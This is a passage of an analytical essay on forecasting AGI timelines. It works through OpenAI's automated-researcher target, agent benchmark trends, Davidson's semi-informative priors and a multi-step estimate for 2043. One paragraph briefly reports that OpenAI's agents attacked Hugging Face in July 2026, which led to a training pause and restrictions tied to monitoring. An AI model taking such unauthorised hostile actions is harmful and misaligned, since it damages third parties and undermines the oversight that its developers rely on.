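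Suppose agents could do half of all three-hour tasks in October, and this length also doubles every four months. By March 2028, 17 months later, they would be able to do half of all 57-hour tasks, or about seven working days of work. They would reach month-long projects around September 2028, half a year late. If the length doubled every three months instead, it would reach about 150 hours by March 2028, and OpenAI would come very close to passing the test on time.

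The outcome could depend on a fairly small difference in the rate of progress, and seven months of data aren't enough to determine the outcome. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends. But better agents may speed up the research that produces their successors.

Averages across tasks also hide the weakest steps of a project. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. If a project needs both and the chances are independent, agents would complete both unaided only 28% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, which a month-long project would need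 more than a three-hour task does.

OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep the agents for three months. This is evidence that the agents are useful, but a tool can be this useful to researchers without being able to replace them.

Together, these points suggest the lower half of the range, perhaps a 25% chance of meeting the test on time. This figure illustrates the method, and a careful forecaster could defend 15% or 40%. For comparison, FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. That forecast concerns a different company and a different test, and it also depends on the company reporting the result.

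### Evidence that should change the estimate

OpenAI's own figures should show fairly early whether it is on course. In the seven months to October, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on four-to-eight-hour tasks doubled about every four months. If that continues, the success rate will rise from 35% to about 68% by June 2027.

Such a result should change the estimate according to how much more likely it is if OpenAI is going to meet the goal than if it isn't. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. If a score near 68% is twice as likely when OpenAI is going to meet the goal, seeing that score changes the odds to 2 to 3 and raises the estimate to 40%. If a score still below 50% is three times as likely when OpenAI is going to miss, seeing that score changes the odds to 1 to 9 and lowers the estimate to 10%. Evidence that agents can finish projects lasting several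 weeks should count for more than either score, because the test is about long projects.

A published threshold and an outside judge shouldn't change the probability much unless they reveal how well the system is doing. A new definition that allowed regular human help would make OpenAI more likely to declare success without making the system more likely to pass the test above.

OpenAI may also decide to go more slowly. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common and AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing power used for models of that class in the analysed training work fell by 59% in a week. But other models took up about 85%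 of the freed computing power, so restricting one model need not slow research as a whole. A six-month pause across all advanced models would be much more serious for a goal 16 months away. If OpenAI missed the date for that reason, the goal would still count as not met on time, but the delay would be little evidence about whether its researchers could eventually meet it.

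## What the record implies for AGI programmes

The 25% estimate for OpenAI's automated researcher concerns one company, one test and one date. AGI is a much broader goal, and sceptics draw a simpler lesson about it from the record of machine learning projects:

1. Most machine learning projects miss their announced goals.
2. AGI is a goal of the same kind, only harder.
3. So announced dates for AGI deserve little credence.

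Success rates run from 0% for executives' predictions about driverless cars to 81% for published trials of medical AI, so whether most projects miss their goals depends on which projects we count. A sceptic can fairly reply that an AGI date is more like a carmaker's promise than a goal for a product ready for trial. That narrows the premise to the claim that developers usually miss public dates for things they have never done before. The ten laboratory and driving goals behind the estimate for OpenAI fit this claim, since only three were met on time. But seven have been met by now, so the claim is largely about delay.

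Someone can doubt that a laboratory will build AGI by its announced date without being confident that nobody will build it by 2036. A forecaster who ignores such announcements still needs another basis for estimating the probability.

### Whether AGI is a goal of the same kind

Practitioners blame most failed company projects on organisational problems, such as a misunderstood task or missing records. An AI laboratory chooses its own tasks and employs people who know how to build models, so its chance of success may be quite different from that of an insurer trying out a chatbot.

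Driverless cars give sceptics a better comparison than surveys of companies' pilot projects do. The cars were late mainly because their software couldn't handle unusual situations, and a system that does nearly all intellectual work will face many more of those than a car does. An argument about AGI should therefore rest on the driving record rather than the surveys.

Driverless taxis now exist even though most developers missed their target dates. AGI would likewise exist as soon as one programme built it. Suppose seven programmes each have a 10% chance of building it by a certain date. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If they depend on the same breakthrough and succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%.

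The laboratories use similar methods and similar chips, so their chances of success are far from independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods are good enough for AGI, that each programme has a 50% chance of success if they are, and that no programme can succeed otherwise. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the seven succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁷), or just under 20%.

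Adding more programmes would barely change that figure. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a background document to Davidson's forecast, mentions forty organisations researching AGI. If each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed (98.5%), but if every organisation's success depends on current methods, the figure stays at 20%. The number of programmes is therefore a reason to raise a sceptic's estimate for the field, perhaps to double it, but not to trust any one company's date.

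### How quickly a success rate can go out of date

A success rate describes the systems available when it was measured. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to do. They collected 240 projects, mostly through the freelancing site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and audio editing. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

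Each agent received the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators then compared the two results and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. They agreed with one another 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These six were cheaper than average and together made up 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, 46% of the work was poor, 36% was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

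Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success had risen about 27-fold, doubling on average in just under three months. A forecast that used 2.5% to predict what agents could do in late 2026 would have underestimated their success rate by a factor of more than 16. The company surveys from 2025 are also out of date, because they describe projects built with the earlier systems.

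The share of company projects reaching production barely changed from 2019 to 2024, so sceptics can argue that better systems don't necessarily help developers meet more of their goals. But a developer could miss half of its announced goals every year and still get closer to AGI, because it can set harder goals as its systems improve, while AGI under a fixed definition doesn't get harder.

### Slow deployment and the missing threshold

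Sceptics can also point out that success on a test comes well before widespread use. Mazeika and colleagues left teamwork and work that requires talking to a client, such as tutoring, out of their test. They acknowledge that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at such work.

An agent's failures also make its successful work less valuable, because a client has to check everything. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an agent costs $10, and checking the agent's work costs $50. A client who tries the agent first pays $60 on every project and another $200 for a freelancer on the 58.7% that the agent fails. The average is about $177, which is 11% less than hiring the freelancer from the start. If checking costs $80, the average rises to $207, and the client does better to skip the agent. An agent that can do 41% of projects may therefore take over much less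 than 41% of the work.

Slow adoption could delay AGI by years if AGI means a program that has replaced most paid work, but not if the program only has to be able to do that work.

AGI has no agreed threshold, so a sceptic could argue that announced dates for it are almost meaningless. A laboratory could declare success under its own definition, as OpenAI did with its research intern. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a definition first, as with the automated researcher. Both estimates below are based on a definition chosen in advance, but the definitions differ, which accounts for a small part of the large gap between the estimates.

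### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a starting point for AGI forecasts that doesn't depend on any announcement. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much work and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036.

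The small-sample correction used earlier gives a first estimate of the chance of building AGI. With no successes in the 64 years to the end of 2020, the chance is 1/66 for 2021 and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those probabilities are implausibly high for a technology like this.

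Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance that AGI would have been reached in the first year of serious effort. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*f*).

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives the original rule. Davidson's central value is 1/300, which works out as follows:

- After 64 failed years, the chance for 2021 is 1/(64 + 300), or 1/364.
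- If 2021 also passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036.
- The chance that all 16 years fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 363/379.
- The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

The formula also implies that the long wait for AGI should lower its estimated probability only slightly. With *f* at 1/300 and no failures yet, the chance of success within the first 16 years would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 years is still 4.2%, because someone who expected AGI to be this hard would not be surprised by such a long wait. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be assuming that AGI was extremely hard from the start, or relying on evidence outside his model.

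### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field. Davidson also tried counting a trial as each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing used to develop the largest AI system. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with about 4% in a typical field. If total work grows at those same rates, it passes through about ten 1% steps a year in AI and four in a typical field. More steps mean more chances of success before 2036:

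| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the calendar-year row, the low, central and high values of *f* are 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100. The last column counts failures only from 2000, on the view that serious work on AGI began only then, so it includes fewer of them.

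Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He gives each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15%, or 8.1%. His full calculation also adjusts the weights to reflect the failures so far, which makes little difference. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

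### What data on success rates could add

The weakest part of the model is *f*, because Davidson had to choose it by judgement. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he writes that he would ideally have used data on how often scientific fields with ambitious goals succeed. Instead he listed about ten achievements that took 78 years on average, including antibiotics, the Moon landing and the discovery of how DNA works. Because the list left out failures, he cut his cautious estimate of *f* to a third to allow for them.

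Better data would come from a list of fields chosen by their goals, before anyone knew the results. Suppose a historian found 21 such fields, followed each for 50 years, and counted 3 successes. That success rate of 14% matches an *f* of 1/300 (50/(299 + 50)). With so few fields, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 5% to 35%, and the matching values of *f* from about 1/900 to 1/95. Davidson's preferred range, which he chose without such data, is 1/1000 to 1/100.

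So a careful history of 21 fields would leave a forecaster about as uncertain as Davidson already was. With 210 fields and 30 successes, the range would narrow to between about 1/440 and 1/205, but there may not be that many comparable fields. The estimate would also depend on which fields the forecaster counted. Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and a list of those would give a much lower *f* than a list of modern engineering projects.

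The record of machine learning projects can't be used to estimate *f*, because it shows how often one developer finishes one task by a certain date, not how often a whole field reaches its main ambition in a given year. If it were used that way, a sceptic who chose the worst record available would end up more optimistic than Davidson. That record, the executives' driving predictions, has an expected success rate of 5% after the small-sample correction. Putting 5% into Davidson's formula gives a 16% chance of AGI by 2036, four times his own calendar-year figure.

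The record can help estimate how late an AGI programme will be, but not how likely it is to succeed. If a laboratory announces AGI for 2028, the record on self-driving goals suggests how much later to expect it, provided that the laboratory will eventually build it.

### Multiplying the necessary steps

Davidson deliberately ignores how anyone would build AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, do the opposite, in an entry to a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which had also published Davidson's forecast. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, including physical work. They then list ten things that must happen by 2043 and give each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

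| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
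| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any list of ten probabilities will produce a low result. The steps would need to average 79% each to reach even 10%, and 93% to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are much less sceptical about later dates, and give 41% for 2100.

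The main objection is that the steps are correlated, so if some of them happen, the others are more likely to happen too. For example, in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. *The multiple stage fallacy* argues that Silver probably didn't imagine how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to reach the later stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that forecasters who refuse to give any stage a high probability can make almost anything look impossible.

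One surprising election doesn't prove that the method fails, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also anticipated the objection that the steps are correlated, and made each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Their probability for chips and electricity, for instance, is substantially higher than it would be if the earlier steps had not happened. If all ten conditional probabilities are right, their product is too, however strongly the steps are correlated.

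The dispute is therefore whether the later figures were raised enough. A world that already has the algorithms for AGI also has AI that can help with research on learning, chips and robots. There are signs of such help today. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites surveys in which the coding speed-up reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though it warns that employees probably overestimate the effect. Suppose such help raised the probability of fast learning to 80%, of low running costs to 50%, and of robots and mass production to 80% each. With the other six probabilities unchanged, the combined probability would be 5.8%, more than 14 times the original figure.

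The probabilities of the last five steps also depend on the earlier ones. Multiplied together, they come to 38%, so the total could not exceed that even if every technical step were certain. But a war matters here only if it delays AGI beyond 2043. If the technology would otherwise be ready in 2032, a five-year delay would still leave it ready before then. The chance of avoiding derailment should therefore be much higher if the technical work goes quickly.

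Progress on one step can sometimes make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose AGI needs costs to fall a hundredfold, and that better algorithms and better chips will each independently cut costs by a factor of 1, 10 or 100, with equal probability. The chance that both deliver at least a tenfold cut is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. But the combined cut is at least a hundredfold in six of the nine equally likely combinations, or 67%. Treating the two as separate hurdles understates the chance of success because it leaves out cases where breakthrough algorithms make up for disappointing chips, or the reverse.

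### How both estimates have fared

Nobody had built AGI by early December 2026 under either definition. This is almost no evidence for or against Davidson's model, because his calendar-year version gave only a 1.6% (6/369) chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Six more years without AGI have lowered the model's chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370, and its chance for the decade to 2036 is now 2.6%.

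Expert opinion moved much more over the same period. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people thought AGI was near after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. They grew sceptical in the second half of 2025, but in early 2026 many experts began predicting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. Davidson's estimate does not swing like this, but only because it leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do.

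Davidson's assumptions about computing already look too cautious. He assumed that spending on it would rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay level, but spending on a single model has already passed that amount. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If each 1% increase in computing counts as a trial, doubling the largest system's computing adds about 70 trials. The trials since 2021 have all failed to produce AGI, which slightly lowers the chance for each new one, but if growth continues there will be many more trials before 2036 than Davidson expected, which on balance should raise his estimate.

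Counting only computing power also misses improvements in algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same chips. In 2023 Davidson published a different model that included them, with a median date for AGI of 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back at that model and the earlier one it grew out of, says that even 2043 now feels late. Its explanation, as quoted by a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grades for 2025, is that algorithms had been improving by 200% a year, not the 30% that the models assumed. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one.

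In 2022 Epoch AI listed the 2021 model's near-term probabilities as a weakness, saying they were too high because AI was then nowhere near AGI. The model ignores the state of the technology, which by now probably makes those probabilities too low. A forecaster can update Davidson's 8% in the same way as the estimate for OpenAI. Suppose the progress since 2021 is five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Odds of 8 to 92 then become 40 to 92, or about 30%. The factor of five is only an illustration, and a sceptic could defend a factor of two, which would give about 15%.

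Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast runs until 2043, so no step on their list has definitively failed or succeeded yet. They cited slow progress on driverless cars as one reason for doubt, but that evidence is weaker now that Waymo and Tesla carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The Remote Labor Index is relevant to their limit of $25 an hour because its projects cost about $22 per hour of a professional's time. Agents can now do two-fifths of that work, but an agent that did all of it could still fall short of AGI.

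Robotics has progressed much less, but Davidson's definition doesn't require robots. Removing the robotics step from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list would raise their total only from 0.4% to 0.7%, while Davidson's calendar-year version gives 6% for 2043. Most of the remaining gap comes from the low probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to fast learning and cheap operation, the steps on which the last three years of progress should have changed forecasts the most.
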